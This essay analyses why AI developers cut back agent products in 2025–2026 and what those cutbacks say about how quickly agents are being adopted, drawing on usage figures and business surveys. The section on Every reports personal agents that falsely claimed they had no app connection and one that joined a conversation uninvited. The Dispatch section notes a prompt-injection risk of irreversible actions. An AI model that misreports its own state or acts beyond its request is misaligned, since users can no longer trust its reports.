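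OpenAI's later actions fit the narrower version. On 9 December its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, publicly confirmed the code red, which had also been described in leaks. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, quotes him calling it "a way of forcing company focus" at a company "doing a bazillion things". Lightcap also said OpenAI was putting more money into helping businesses with longer and more complex tasks, which is work for agents. Codex then grew to 5 million weekly users by the end of May. OpenAI evidently kept building agents for work while it postponed some consumer agents.

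The press accounts don't establish how many people changed teams, how long Altman expected the delay to last, or whether the delayed agents had problems of their own. ChatGPT agent had lost at least three-quarters of its users by then, which may have made other consumer agents easier to postpone. But Altman also postponed advertising, which is how Google makes money from search. OpenAI was therefore willing to delay products with obvious commercial value, so a postponement is weak evidence that a product was failing.

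### What a percentage point of retention is worth

A rough calculation shows why a company in OpenAI's position might put its main assistant first. ChatGPT had about 35 million paying weekly users in mid-2025. At $20 a month each, they would have brought in $700 million a month. An improvement to ChatGPT that kept one more percentage point of them subscribed would retain 350,000 subscriptions, worth $7 million a month.

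An agent included in the same subscription brings in revenue only if it keeps or attracts subscribers. To match that $7 million by keeping subscribers, an agent with 1 million users would need 350,000 of them, or 35%, to be people who would have cancelled without it. That is a high share for one feature, since most of its users presumably value the rest of ChatGPT too.

In general, if the main product has *N* paying users, the agent has *A* users, and the improvement would keep an extra share *g* of all payers, then

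share of the agent's users who must stay because of it = *g* × *N* ÷ *A*

At ChatGPT agent's peak of 4 million users, the required share would have been about 9%. With 1 million users and the 100 million paying subscribers ChatGPT had by December 2026, it would be 100%. An agent whose audience stays the same size therefore becomes harder to justify as the main product grows.

Computing costs further increase the revenue an agent needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the agent's 1 million users uses $5 more of computing a month than an ordinary subscriber. The agent would then have to bring in $12 million to match the improvement, which means keeping 60% of its users from leaving.

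This calculation leaves out several things that favour agents. Some subscribers pay $200 a month, so keeping one of them is worth as much as keeping ten on the $20 plan, and heavy agent users are probably more likely to choose the expensive plan. A good agent can also attract new customers. Most importantly, a company that expects agents to become its main product has a reason to fund them before they pay for themselves. No public figures show whether the work Altman ordered kept even one more percent of subscribers. A delay could make sense for the reasons in this example, but OpenAI may have decided for other reasons.

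### Project Mariner

Google rationed Mariner long before closing it. Only AI Ultra subscribers had access, and they could run up to ten tasks at once on Google's virtual machines, "subject to available capacity", according to *How to use Project Mariner*. Each task needed computing power for both the virtual machine and the model that interpreted the screenshots. On the same page, Google told users to supervise the agent closely when a task was important or involved sensitive accounts, which would have removed much of the benefit of running ten at once.

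By March 2026 Google had moved some of Mariner's staff to higher-priority projects. The Decoder, citing Wired, reports that Google confirmed the changes and said the team's expertise would go into other products, including Gemini Agent. Google closed Mariner on 4 May without warning. In a notice quoted by APH Networks, it wrote that Mariner's "technology voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for "complex tasks". According to Android Authority, Google was also adding most of Mariner's features to the Gemini API, which lets other companies build them into their own software.

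In effect, Google closed Mariner and merged its technology. The notice contains no explanation, but computing cost is a likely reason, given the limits on who could use the product. Developers and customers were also turning to text-based agents, and Google had announced Gemini Agent the year before, so it had two products for similar tasks.

Low usage may have contributed to the decision to cut back Mariner, but this would be hard to judge even with usage figures. So few people had access to Mariner that low usage would be weak evidence of low demand.

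Google continued to make agents. On 20 May, Willison (2026) wrote about Gemini Spark, a new Google agent, and worried that many people would soon trust it with very sensitive data. Google also announced that its open-source coding tool, Gemini CLI, would stop working with its subscription plans on 18 June and that a new closed-source tool, Antigravity CLI, would replace it. Within about six weeks, Google retired one agent, withdrew another from its subscribers, and directed users of both to newer products.

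### Consolidation in China

China's largest technology companies cut back more products than their American competitors. 凤凰网科技's *一年卖了5000万，第一批明星AI产品还是下线了* (2026) lists closures and mergers at Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba between March and November 2026. It argues that these companies have stopped trying to sell AI as separate tools but haven't retreated from it. The cases fit that description fairly well, although they don't all have the same cause.

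Regulation probably explains the closures in July. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's most popular assistants, had let users create their own agents. Both companies announced on the same day that these agents would stop working on 15 July, when new Chinese rules on human-like AI took effect. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) notes the close timing, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the rules restrict products that encourage emotional dependence. Because the rules didn't define this clearly, companies preferred to drop the feature. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June.

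The rules suggest that many of these "agents" were custom chatbots with a personality, not software that carries out tasks. If so, their closure has little to do with whether autonomous agents work or sell.

Alibaba's office agents were a clearer case of duplication. On 3 August the company combined QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong into a single product, Qwen Office, and put the new head of its workplace app DingTalk in charge. A company that sells three office agents has to develop, support and advertise each one, and customers have to work out which they need.

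Tencent created the same problem for itself. CnTechPost's *Tencent expands desktop AI lineup with QClaw following WorkBuddy debut* (2026) reports that the company began testing QClaw one day after launching WorkBuddy. Both were desktop agents for office work. QClaw was a simplified version of OpenClaw that people could control from their phones through the messaging app WeChat. Tencent launched an international test version on 21 April and promised that users could have it running within three minutes (Tencent, 2026).

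In July Tencent moved QClaw's business and part of its team into the department that makes WorkBuddy, according to press reports cited in 凤凰网科技's *腾讯QClaw宣布12月24日停运，即日起停止新用户注册* (2026). On 24 September, 188 days after the public test began, Tencent announced that QClaw would close on 24 December. *腾讯回应QClaw停止运营* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent said it was pooling resources to offer a better agent service. Tencent gave users a tool for moving their data to WorkBuddy and 1,000 credits for doing so.

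Tencent's explanation is believable because the company combined the departments before closing the duplicate product, and it paid customers to stay. But Tencent also had to choose which product to keep, and it published no usage figures that would show whether it kept WorkBuddy because it was more popular or merely because it belonged to the stronger department.

Customers can lose a lot even when a company offers a replacement. Tencent launched Yuanqi in May 2024 to let people build chatbots without writing code, for example to answer messages sent to a WeChat account. When Yuanqi closed on 9 November 2026, those bots stopped answering. Tencent directed users to ADP, its platform for businesses, where they had to rewrite their instructions, set up their tools again and reconnect their accounts. A small business that has had to rebuild an agent once may hesitate to depend on another.

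### Why the market leader stopped selling

ByteDance's Coze, a Chinese product that led its market, let people without programming skills build AI applications by arranging steps on a canvas. On 29 October 2026, ByteDance announced that it would stop selling Coze's enterprise plans to new customers on 30 November. Some older plans will end on 31 December 2026, and the current enterprise plans will end a year later, according to 东方财富网's *字节AI应用“扣子”将全面下线 团队此前已并入豆包* (2026).

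That article's headline says that all of Coze will go offline, but the announcement is narrower. *字节旗下扣子* (每经网, 2026) reports that the Coze team is combining its business products and planning new ones to sell to companies. ByteDance is ending some customers' plans and replacing a product line, but it hasn't said that it will stop selling agents to businesses.

凤凰网科技 blames the small size of the market. The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese companies spent about 250 million yuan on public-cloud platforms for building agents in 2025. Coze had the largest share, 19.3%, ahead of Baidu's 13.9% and Tencent's 12.6%. By the site's calculation, Coze's share was worth about 48 million yuan, or roughly $7 million. That is a small sum for a company of ByteDance's size, and the site argues that this amount couldn't cover the research, computing and customer support the platform needed.

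Coze had about 4.58 million monthly visitors in June 2025, according to *份额第一却被字节下线* (李, 2026). But 48 million yuan would cover a year of the standard enterprise plan, at 498 yuan a month, for only about 8,000 firms. Evidently, few of the many people who liked building things on Coze paid much for it.

In July 2026, three months before the announcement, ByteDance raised the price of that plan to 980 yuan and the number of included users from two to five. The price per user fell from 249 yuan to 196, so the bill nearly doubled for a firm with two users but fell for a firm with five. ByteDance seems to have been looking for larger customers rather than making a last attempt to turn a profit. It decided to stop before the new price had been given a fair test.

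The 48 million yuan also understates Coze's value to ByteDance, because IDC counted only revenue from the platforms, not what customers paid to run the AI models behind them. A platform that loses money can still be worth keeping if it brings in customers for the models. No public figures show how much model revenue Coze brought in or how much it cost to run.

A lack of business demand is an unlikely explanation, given IDC's other figures. Chinese companies spent 1.75 billion yuan, seven times as much, on agent platforms installed on private systems. ByteDance also led that market, where its HiAgent product had a 17.8% share. By the same kind of calculation, HiAgent earned about 310 million yuan, more than six times as much as Coze. Businesses were willing to pay for agents fitted to their own systems and procedures, but would pay little for a standard monthly subscription.

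Another explanation, from 李, is that better models made Coze's method less useful. When ByteDance launched Coze at the end of 2023, a model could write a summary but couldn't reliably produce a daily news briefing alone. On Coze, a user could set up searching, removing duplicates, sorting and summarizing as separate steps. Someone who wanted to check revenue figures had to specify in advance what should happen if two numbers disagreed. A newer agent can decide what to look up next, so the user no longer has to plan the whole sequence.

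This is probably part of the reason, but fixed steps have advantages that better models don't remove. If a briefing leaves out an important story, the user can check each step to find where it was lost. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 fixed the order of their agents' work on purpose. Better models are therefore a greater threat to Coze's business with customers who used fixed steps only because the model couldn't plan than with those who wanted control.

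Duplication also played a part. ByteDance had already moved the Coze team into Doubao, which had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile quoted by 凤凰网科技. ByteDance has to persuade people to install a separate tool, while a feature inside Doubao reaches them in an app they already use. An improvement that matters to even 1% of Doubao's users reaches 4.19 million people, nearly as many as visited Coze in a month in mid-2025.

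### Every's personal agents

The evidence that low use led to a cutback is stronger in a much smaller case. In 2026, Every, an American publisher that also makes software, gave each of its employees a personal agent. The agents ran on Plus One, the company's hosted version of OpenClaw, and worked in its Slack chat. The company also planned to offer Plus One to its subscribers.

Every (2026) reported in May that, a few weeks after the launch, the frustration the agents caused outweighed the work they saved. Some insisted they had no connection to an app when they did. Others answered requests with an error message, and one joined a conversation uninvited after months of silence. A few were useful, including one that handled bug reports, but they needed constant upkeep. Every concluded that one agent per employee was "the wrong starting point" and planned to replace them with shared agents,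 each with a defined job.

Plus One was also expensive to run. Shipper explained in *Introducing Plus One* that each agent needed its own virtual server in the cloud, and Every was still looking for a price at which it could afford to give every subscriber an agent. A server costs money even when the agent is idle, so low use raises the cost of each completed task.

In October, Every replaced Plus One with a single agent for the whole company. ClawBeat's *Why We Replaced Personal Agents With One for the Whole Company* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Every's announcement, attributes the change to high upkeep and low retention. Employees often found borrowing a colleague's specialised agent more useful than using their own. Every also deleted more than 86,000 lines of code and moved to a service in which Anthropic runs the underlying system.

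A shared agent spreads the time spent on setup over everyone who uses it. Suppose an agent needs two hours of adjustment a week and saves each user half an hour. A personal agent would then take up an hour and a half more each week than it saves. An agent shared by 20 people would save a net eight hours a week if they all need the same kind of help. That condition matters because a shared agent can't easily learn how each person likes to work, which is the main attraction of a personal one.

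Every's experience is a poor guide to personal agents in general because it was one small company running early software that it had to maintain itself. Its chief executive, Shipper, later came to like his dot despite its bugs, so much of the trouble with Plus One may have come from the cost of keeping so many OpenClaw agents working. A company the size of OpenAI can spread that cost over millions of customers.

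### Anthropic's Dispatch

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced Dispatch, a feature of its office agent, Claude Cowork. Dispatch let users send requests from a phone for Claude to carry out on their desktop computer, with access to the files and programs there. For instance, someone on a train could ask for a report based on a spreadsheet saved at home.

MacStories' *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork* found Dispatch slow at launch. Anthropic's *Dispatch in Claude Cowork* acknowledged that working through the screen was slower and warned that the agent stopped if the computer went to sleep or the user closed the Claude app.

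Anthropic has closed Dispatch to new users, but existing users can keep it "for now", according to *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*. Anthropic directs everyone else to cloud sessions, which run on its servers and continue when the user's computer is off. It is also combining Cowork with its ordinary chat product so that customers no longer have to choose between them.

The most likely reason is that cloud sessions made Dispatch unnecessary for most tasks. They remove its most awkward limitation, and one way of sending work from a phone is easier to maintain and explain than two. Security may also have been a reason. Anthropic warns that with Dispatch, a malicious link or manipulated instruction could lead to irreversible actions on the user's computer. But it doesn't give this as the reason for turning new users away, and it still lets existing users use Dispatch.

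Cloud sessions can't fully replace Dispatch, which can open files that exist only on the user's computer and operate desktop programs that have no online version. Some people still need Dispatch for these tasks, which may be why Anthropic hasn't yet set a closing date.

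## What a cutback shows about the pace of deployment

Anthropic probably closed Dispatch to new users because it had built something better, but people often take a cutback as a sign that agents are far from ordinary use. Six months after ChatGPT agent launched, when most of its users had left, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI seemed "ready to pull the plug". On 3 November 2026, Forlini asked whether computing costs had left the push for personal agents "dead on arrival". Both described real problems, but Forter was still counting orders from ChatGPT agent in late November, and OpenAI extended dots to its $20 plan 29 days after Forlini's article.

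Written out in full, the common argument has three premises:

1. A developer cuts a product when it expects little from it soon.
2. Developers know best how ready their agents are.
3. The product that the developer cut stands for agents in general.
4. Therefore, wide use of agents is far off.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a company's "soon" may mean the next few months. *What OpenAI's 'code red' will accomplish* (Nusca, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Brad Lightcap saying of the code red, "We will come out of it." An agent that isn't worth funding in December may be worth funding by July, so the argument must also assume that the problem behind the cutback will take years to fix.

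### Do developers cut only what they expect little from?

SpaceX's Grok Bot is a counterexample. Osmonbekov reports that its paid weekly users doubled between September and early October 2026, and that Musk told analysts he had never seen a product grow so fast. Less than two weeks later, Musk explained to a subscriber why the company couldn't afford to serve the agent so generously.

SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and customers are renewing such contracts at higher prices. SpaceX can't rent out the computing power that Grok Bot uses, so it might ration even a profitable agent if renting paid better. Musk aims to split the computing power evenly between SpaceX's own products and the companies that rent it, though he thinks Grok Bot may end up using most of it.

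Rivalry can have the same effect, as when Altman postponed both agents and advertising to defend ChatGPT against Gemini.

A defender of the argument can reply that a company short of computing or staff still has to choose what to cut, and will cut the products it expects least from. OpenAI's choices fit this, since it delayed agents for health and shopping but put more money into business tasks. So a cutback gives some information about how the developer ranks its products. But that ranking depends on what the company expects each product to earn in the near future, so a low-ranked product can still be good.

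An agent that costs more to run than customers will pay isn't commercially ready, however fast it grows, so rationing is fair evidence about the product at that moment. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because running costs have been falling quickly. Meta, which also finds Muse costly to run, expects to make it ten times as efficient within a year. That forecast may be optimistic, since Meta is the seller, but even a much smaller improvement could change which customers it can afford to serve.

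### Do developers know best?

OpenAI has often misjudged demand. The Information called Altman's January 2025 forecast for agents overly optimistic, and ChatGPT agent fell short of OpenAI's usage goal. In October 2025 the company launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Altman described Atlas as a once-in-a-decade opportunity, according to 华尔街见闻's *297天后回收Atlas，OpenAI产品战略之变*. OpenAI closed the browser less than ten months after its launch.

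OpenAI was too optimistic about user growth even for ChatGPT, its main assistant, despite years of data on how people used it. Palazzolo and Woo report in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

All of these errors were too optimistic, which strengthens the argument from cutbacks. A developer risks little by making an optimistic forecast at launch, and the forecast also serves as advertising. Closing a product is embarrassing, and the developer makes that decision using usage and cost figures that outsiders never see. If a usually optimistic company gives up on a product, the product was probably doing badly.

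This is a good reason to trust a cutback more than a launch-day promise, but the developer's private figures cover only its current product. In December 2025 OpenAI knew how few people were using ChatGPT agent, but it couldn't know how those people would respond to a better model or what a competitor would release. Nine months later Meta launched Muse, which attracted 10 million users in about six weeks. OpenAI launched dots three weeks after Muse, and even then Altman told Ortiz that one reason for starting small was to learn how people would use them.

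### Does one product stand for agents in general?

Browser agents declined in the first half of 2026 while coding agents grew. Google closed Mariner in May, and over the same months Codex grew from fewer than 1 million weekly users to 5 million, the fastest growth in the market. Mariner's closure was therefore not typical of the market as a whole.

A discontinued product may not even be representative of its own type. OpenAI moved much of Atlas into the ChatGPT desktop app. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files, and a second browser on OpenAI's servers where agents work remotely. One student who had used Atlas for more than 280 days told reporters that it had kept improving until OpenAI announced the closure. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI closed Atlas because it wanted to concentrate staff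 and computing on ChatGPT, Codex and its business products.

The best reply is that coding agents are unusual, because most work has no automatic tests and most people don't write software. Wide use requires agents that ordinary people want for everyday tasks, so the failure of a general-purpose agent could be more informative than the success of a specialised one.

This reply would be decisive if general-purpose agents had stayed unpopular, but shopping through agents grew very fast in the autumn of 2026, though it remained a tiny share of all orders. The cutbacks of 2025 and early 2026 were therefore fair evidence that consumers didn't want the browser agents of that time, but they showed little about work agents or later consumer agents.

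### How far one cutback should move a forecast

Suppose that someone thinks slow and fast progress towards wide use are equally likely. Suppose also that a given developer has an 80% chance of cutting back an agent product if progress is slow and a 60% chance if it is fast. These numbers are invented, but the second should be high, because fast progress makes products obsolete. Now imagine 100 possible futures, 50 slow and 50 fast. The developer makes a cutback in 40 of the slow ones and 30 of the fast ones. Of the 70 futures with a cutback, 40 are slow, so

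chance of slow progress = 40 ÷ 70 ≈ 57%

The news should therefore move an even bet by only seven percentage points. The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two chances, here 80 to 60. The table shows how the result changes with other invented figures.

| Event | Chance if progress is slow | Chance if progress is fast | Resulting chance of slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutback | 80% | 60% | 57% |
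| One cutback, equally likely either way | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| One cutback, when better models quickly replace old products | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| No cutback | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Several firms abandon the same task for the same reason, without a replacement | 30% | 5% | 86% |

If better models make cutbacks common enough, a cutback becomes slight evidence of fast progress. With the original figures, learning that a developer cut nothing should move the forecast by 17 points, more than twice as much as a cutback does, because that is less expected. However, journalists seldom report that a company has kept all its products.

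With the original figures, eight independent cutbacks would raise the chance of slow progress to 91%. But real cutbacks often share causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a new regulation, so eight headlines may contain little more information than two or three.

A pattern like the one in the last row would be much stronger evidence. If several developers gave up on booking travel, for example, they would be unlikely to all have the same staffing problem or a duplicate product. A shared reason, such as too many wrong bookings at any affordable price, would suggest that the task itself was the problem. The lack of a replacement would rule out a merger with another product. The evidence would be stronger still if the developers were giving up paying customers, because stopping would lose them revenue.

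None of the main cutbacks between December 2025 and December 2026 fits this description. Google and OpenAI both closed products that browsed the web but moved the technology elsewhere. ByteDance and Alibaba dropped user-made agents on the same day, probably because of a new regulation.

### OpenAI's year as a test

A forecaster who knew only about the memo of 1 December 2025 would probably have predicted few new agents from OpenAI in 2026. The prediction would have depended partly on which news story the forecaster read, since the Associated Press reported a delay to a few consumer agents and Bloomberg reported a delay to agents in general.

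Other evidence soon pointed the other way. After the memo, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, published her plan for the coming year, *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. She promised that ChatGPT would become a "personal super-assistant" that acts without waiting for a request. She included Pulse, one of the products Altman had just delayed, and also promised businesses a common system for running agents. The description closely resembles dots. But a forecaster would have had good reason to discount the plan, since OpenAI had also made large promises about agents for 2025.

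OpenAI's past launches would have been a better guide than the memo or the plan. In 2025 it released Operator in January, Codex in May, ChatGPT agent in July and Atlas in October. Those dates alone suggest another agent would arrive within months.

By June 2026 OpenAI was planning to rebuild ChatGPT around agents. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI plans to overhaul ChatGPT into 'super app' in upcoming update*, citing the Financial Times, quotes a senior employee: "Chat is dead." Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* reports that on 9 July the company launched ChatGPT Work, merged Codex into the desktop app and retired Atlas. Headlines about only Atlas or only ChatGPT Work would have given opposite impressions of that day's decisions.

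Dots followed in September, ten months after the memo, and reached the $20 plan in December, a year and a day after the memo. A prediction that OpenAI would stay away from consumer agents would have been badly wrong, but wide use could still be far off. The December release leaves out ChatGPT's free users, who far outnumber its subscribers. At the September launch, Altman said only that a mass-market product for billions of people would come "someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*.

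The user counts also don't show how long people will keep using these agents, since ChatGPT agent seemed to be doing well in its first weeks too. The Next Web points out that the 10 million weekly users OpenAI reported in July for Codex and ChatGPT Work is the company's own estimate, and doesn't show how many people pay or how often they return once the novelty fades. The same is true of Muse's 10 million.

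### Launches can mislead too

The launches of 2026 don't prove that agents are ready, either. If a developer has a 90% chance of launching an agent that is ready and a 70% chance of launching one that isn't, a launch raises the probability that the agent is ready from 50% to only 56%.

Developers have many reasons to launch early. Meta's success with Muse pressured OpenAI to respond. OpenAI also needs money. Forlini, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion in late 2026, even after lowering both its target and the valuation it was asking for. A popular new agent could help persuade investors, even if customers can't rely on it.

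On 22 July, thirteen days after launching ChatGPT Work, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a service that helps firms deploy agents. Its announcement described the challenge for firms as making agents "reliable enough to do high-value work in production". OpenAI had a reason to emphasise this problem because it was selling a solution, but early testers also noticed a gap. Platformer quotes Katie Parrott of Every, who called GPT-5.6, the model behind ChatGPT Work, Every's favourite to collaborate with. Parrott and her colleagues still used Anthropic's Fable for work they wanted to hand off completely.

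A launch is more informative when the developer has stated its conditions in advance. OpenAI had said it would release dots more widely only once they were more efficient, so the December release is decent evidence about cost, but not about whether subscribers will trust their dots with important work.

### Better signals

Retention, the share of new users who are still using an agent some months later, is more useful than a weekly total. If an agent gains *n* new users a week and keeps a share *r* of its users from each week to the next, its total settles at

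weekly users = *n* ÷ (1 − *r*)

An agent that gains 2 million users a week and keeps half of its users from each week to the next levels off at 4 million users, as does one that gains 500,000 a week and keeps 87.5%. After 12 weeks, the first agent still has about one in 4,000 of the users who joined in a given week, while the second has about one in five. Retention figures have to measure use of the agent itself, because someone can keep paying for ChatGPT without ever opening a dot.

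A second useful measure is unattended work, meaning the share of tasks that an agent finishes acceptably without anyone stepping in, and how long those tasks would take a person. Running time isn't enough, since an agent can work for hours and produce nothing usable. A fall in approvals is a sign of progress only if the error rate holds steady, because people may have stopped reading the requests. For now, even OpenAI's advertising for dots includes supervision. In one example, a dot notices that a recently bought television has become $300 cheaper, but waits for the owner's approval before requesting a refund.

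The price per accepted result shows whether the work is worth buying, and it is especially informative when the seller charges only for results the customer accepts. Suppose each attempt costs the seller $4 and the price is $6 per accepted result. The seller breaks even if two-thirds of attempts succeed and loses money below that, so a seller who makes this offer is betting on the agent's reliability. Buyers would still need to check what counts as accepted, because the seller could otherwise charge for customer-service chats that people closed after giving up.

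Insurers also lose money when they misjudge an agent. Lower premiums for the same cover, higher payout limits, and policies that cover prompt injection would suggest that insurers are growing more confident. An insurer that charges $2,000 a year to cover a single loss of $100,000 must expect that loss in fewer than one year in fifty, or it would lose money on average. Insurers need several years of claims before they can price a new risk well, so their terms will probably improve later than the agents do. An exclusion may mean only that the insurer doesn't yet know how large the risk is.

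## Measuring and forecasting wide use

Data on how many customers keep using agents, and how much work agents do unattended, would show how fast agents are spreading, but the companies that sell agents seldom publish either. Government surveys about AI cover many thousands of businesses but usually don't separate agents from chat. Estimates of how widely people use agents can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on what counts as use.

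### Five levels of use

Suppose that a firm with 1,000 employees buys an agent for all of them. The figures below are invented.

| Level | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employees who could use the agent | 100% |
| One trial | Employees who have ever given it a task | 40% |
| Weekly use | Employees who used it in the past week | 15% |
| Share of tasks | The firm's tasks that the agent does, if weekly users give it a tenth of their work | 1.5% |
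| Share without checking | The firm's tasks that the agent does and nobody checks, if people check four in five | 0.3% |

The seller could truthfully announce that the whole firm has adopted its agent, but an economist looking for an effect on output would find that the agent does 1.5% of the work.

Real figures are scarcer for the items lower on this list. ChatGPT Work has been available on every ChatGPT plan since July 2026. In September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 35 million weekly users, about 3% of the number who used ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't published what share of these users' work the agents did, or how much of the agents' work anyone checked.

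Wide use means regular use, so it starts at the third level. Effects on jobs and output depend mostly on the fourth level. The fifth affects how much money an agent saves, but a firm can make full use of agents and still check every payment.

### What official surveys count

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. At first it asked only about use in producing goods and services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump must come from the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series would overstate the growth in AI use.

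Under the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share of firms using AI at 17.3% for early November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it therefore rose from 0.21 to 0.33. If that ratio keeps growing at the same percentage rate, half of American firms will use AI by about the end of 2028. If the share grows in a straight line instead, it will reach half in autumn 2029.

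These percentages give every firm equal weight, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer set of questions that the Bureau asked from November 2025. It found that about 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Large firms are still more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) used data that the Bureau released in October to calculate recent averages of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

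Use within these firms was limited. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace or create tasks. Only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted for these questions responded. With 117,000 responses, random error is small, but the estimates will be too high if firms interested in AI were more willing to answer.

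The main European and British surveys also cover AI in general.

| Survey | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Any AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% of firms, September–October 2026 |
| Eurostat | Any of several AI technologies; firms with 10 or more employees | 20% of EU firms, 2025 |
| UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) | Some form of AI | 25% of firms, December 2025 |
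| ONS, by technology | Large language models; firms with 10 or more employees | 18% of UK firms, June 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey (US) | Generative AI for work | 41% of individuals, November 2025 |

The EU share has risen from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports a rise of 15 percentage points in just over two years. Survey wording affects the figures in Britain too. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) puts AI use at 41%, but only among businesses that handle digitised data. These make up 86% of all British businesses, so the overall share would be about 35% if the rest use no AI.

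None of the figures in the table counts agents separately. In the ONS breakdown, a law firm that asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter and one that has an agent process its invoices could both count as users of large language models. But any firm that uses an agent also uses AI, so the business surveys give a rough upper limit on agent use. If their samples are representative, no more than about a quarter of American firms were using agents in early October 2026, and probably far fewer.

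The ceiling is rough because managers don't always know how their staff use AI. For *AI Adoption Research*, an earlier UK government survey, interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology at each of 3,500 businesses, so the survey misses tools employees use unofficially. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI at some American firms that reported no AI use as a business. This helps explain why surveys of individuals give higher figures, such as the 41% in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). In the EU, about a fifth of people aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work, according to data.europa.eu.

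AI use can also be widespread but take up very little of people's time. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* reported that the average British firm using AI had 1.6 kinds of AI tool in 2026, up from 1.4 three years earlier.

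### OpenAI's figures for Europe

OpenAI's October 2026 report on Europe measures agent use separately, counting anything people do through Codex or ChatGPT Work. By the end of September, these products generated more than half of the tokens that ChatGPT's business customers in the EU received, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe despite 8-fold surge* (2026). Europa Press' *Los agentes ya suponen el 55% del uso de la IA* (2026) gives the share as 55% and, in its headline, calls it a share of AI use at EU companies.

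That description is too broad in two ways. The figure covers only organisations that pay for OpenAI's business plans, and it measures text, not work. Agents write so many tokens that they can dominate the total while doing few of the tasks. If an average agent task produces *k* times as many tokens as an average chat request, and agents account for a share *s* of all tokens, then

agents' share of requests = *s* ÷ (*s* + *k* × (1 − *s*))

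If an agent task produces 20,000 tokens and a chat answer 500, *k* is 40, and a token share of 55% would mean that agents handled only 3% of requests. The true value of *k* isn't public. One agent task may also replace many chat requests, so 3% may understate the agents' contribution. Either way, a firm can't tell from the 55% how much of its competitors' work agents are doing.

The national rankings have the same problem. Agents' share of tokens was 85% in Lithuania, 81% in Cyprus, 79% in Hungary and 22% in Slovenia. In a press release carried by ELTA's *„OpenAI“ tyrimas*, Lithuania's economy ministry cited the country's first place as evidence that Lithuanian organisations adopt advanced technology quickly. Yet Cyprus came second, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) places it only just above the EU's lowest group for the share of firms using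 AI at all. In a small country, a few companies that run coding agents all day could produce most of the tokens.

Weekly agent users at small and medium-sized EU businesses increased more than eightfold between early May and 5 October. Growth was more than fivefold in every member state and reached 12.1-fold in Belgium. Webindia123 doesn't report the starting number, so agents could still be rare, and the figures cover businesses that were already OpenAI customers.

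OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex alone accounted for 64% of tokens at large customers worldwide in June. Europe's figure for agents was 55% three months later, even though it also counted ChatGPT Work. This suggests that European firms are behind, but the European figure also covers smaller customers, who may use agents less everywhere. OpenAI concedes that tokens are an imperfect measure of value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

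### How earlier forecasts have done

Three sets of forecasts from 2025 are specific enough to check. Sam Altman made the first in January. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company builds increasingly capable agents. Gartner published the third in June.

| Forecast | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
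| Altman: the first agents may "join the workforce" | 2025 | Happened on a small scale |
| Altman: they may materially change companies' output | 2025 | Didn't happen at most firms |
| *AI 2027*: consumer agents struggle to win wide use | Mid-2025 | Happened |
| *AI 2027*: a new agent model costs a tenth as much as its predecessor | Late 2026 | Happened, roughly |
| *AI 2027*: turmoil in the job market for junior programmers | Late 2026 | Unclear |
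| *AI 2027*: AI outperforms the best human programmers | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: a cheap AI remote worker goes on public sale | July 2027 | Not yet due |
| Gartner: firms cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Gartner: agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 2028 | Not yet due |

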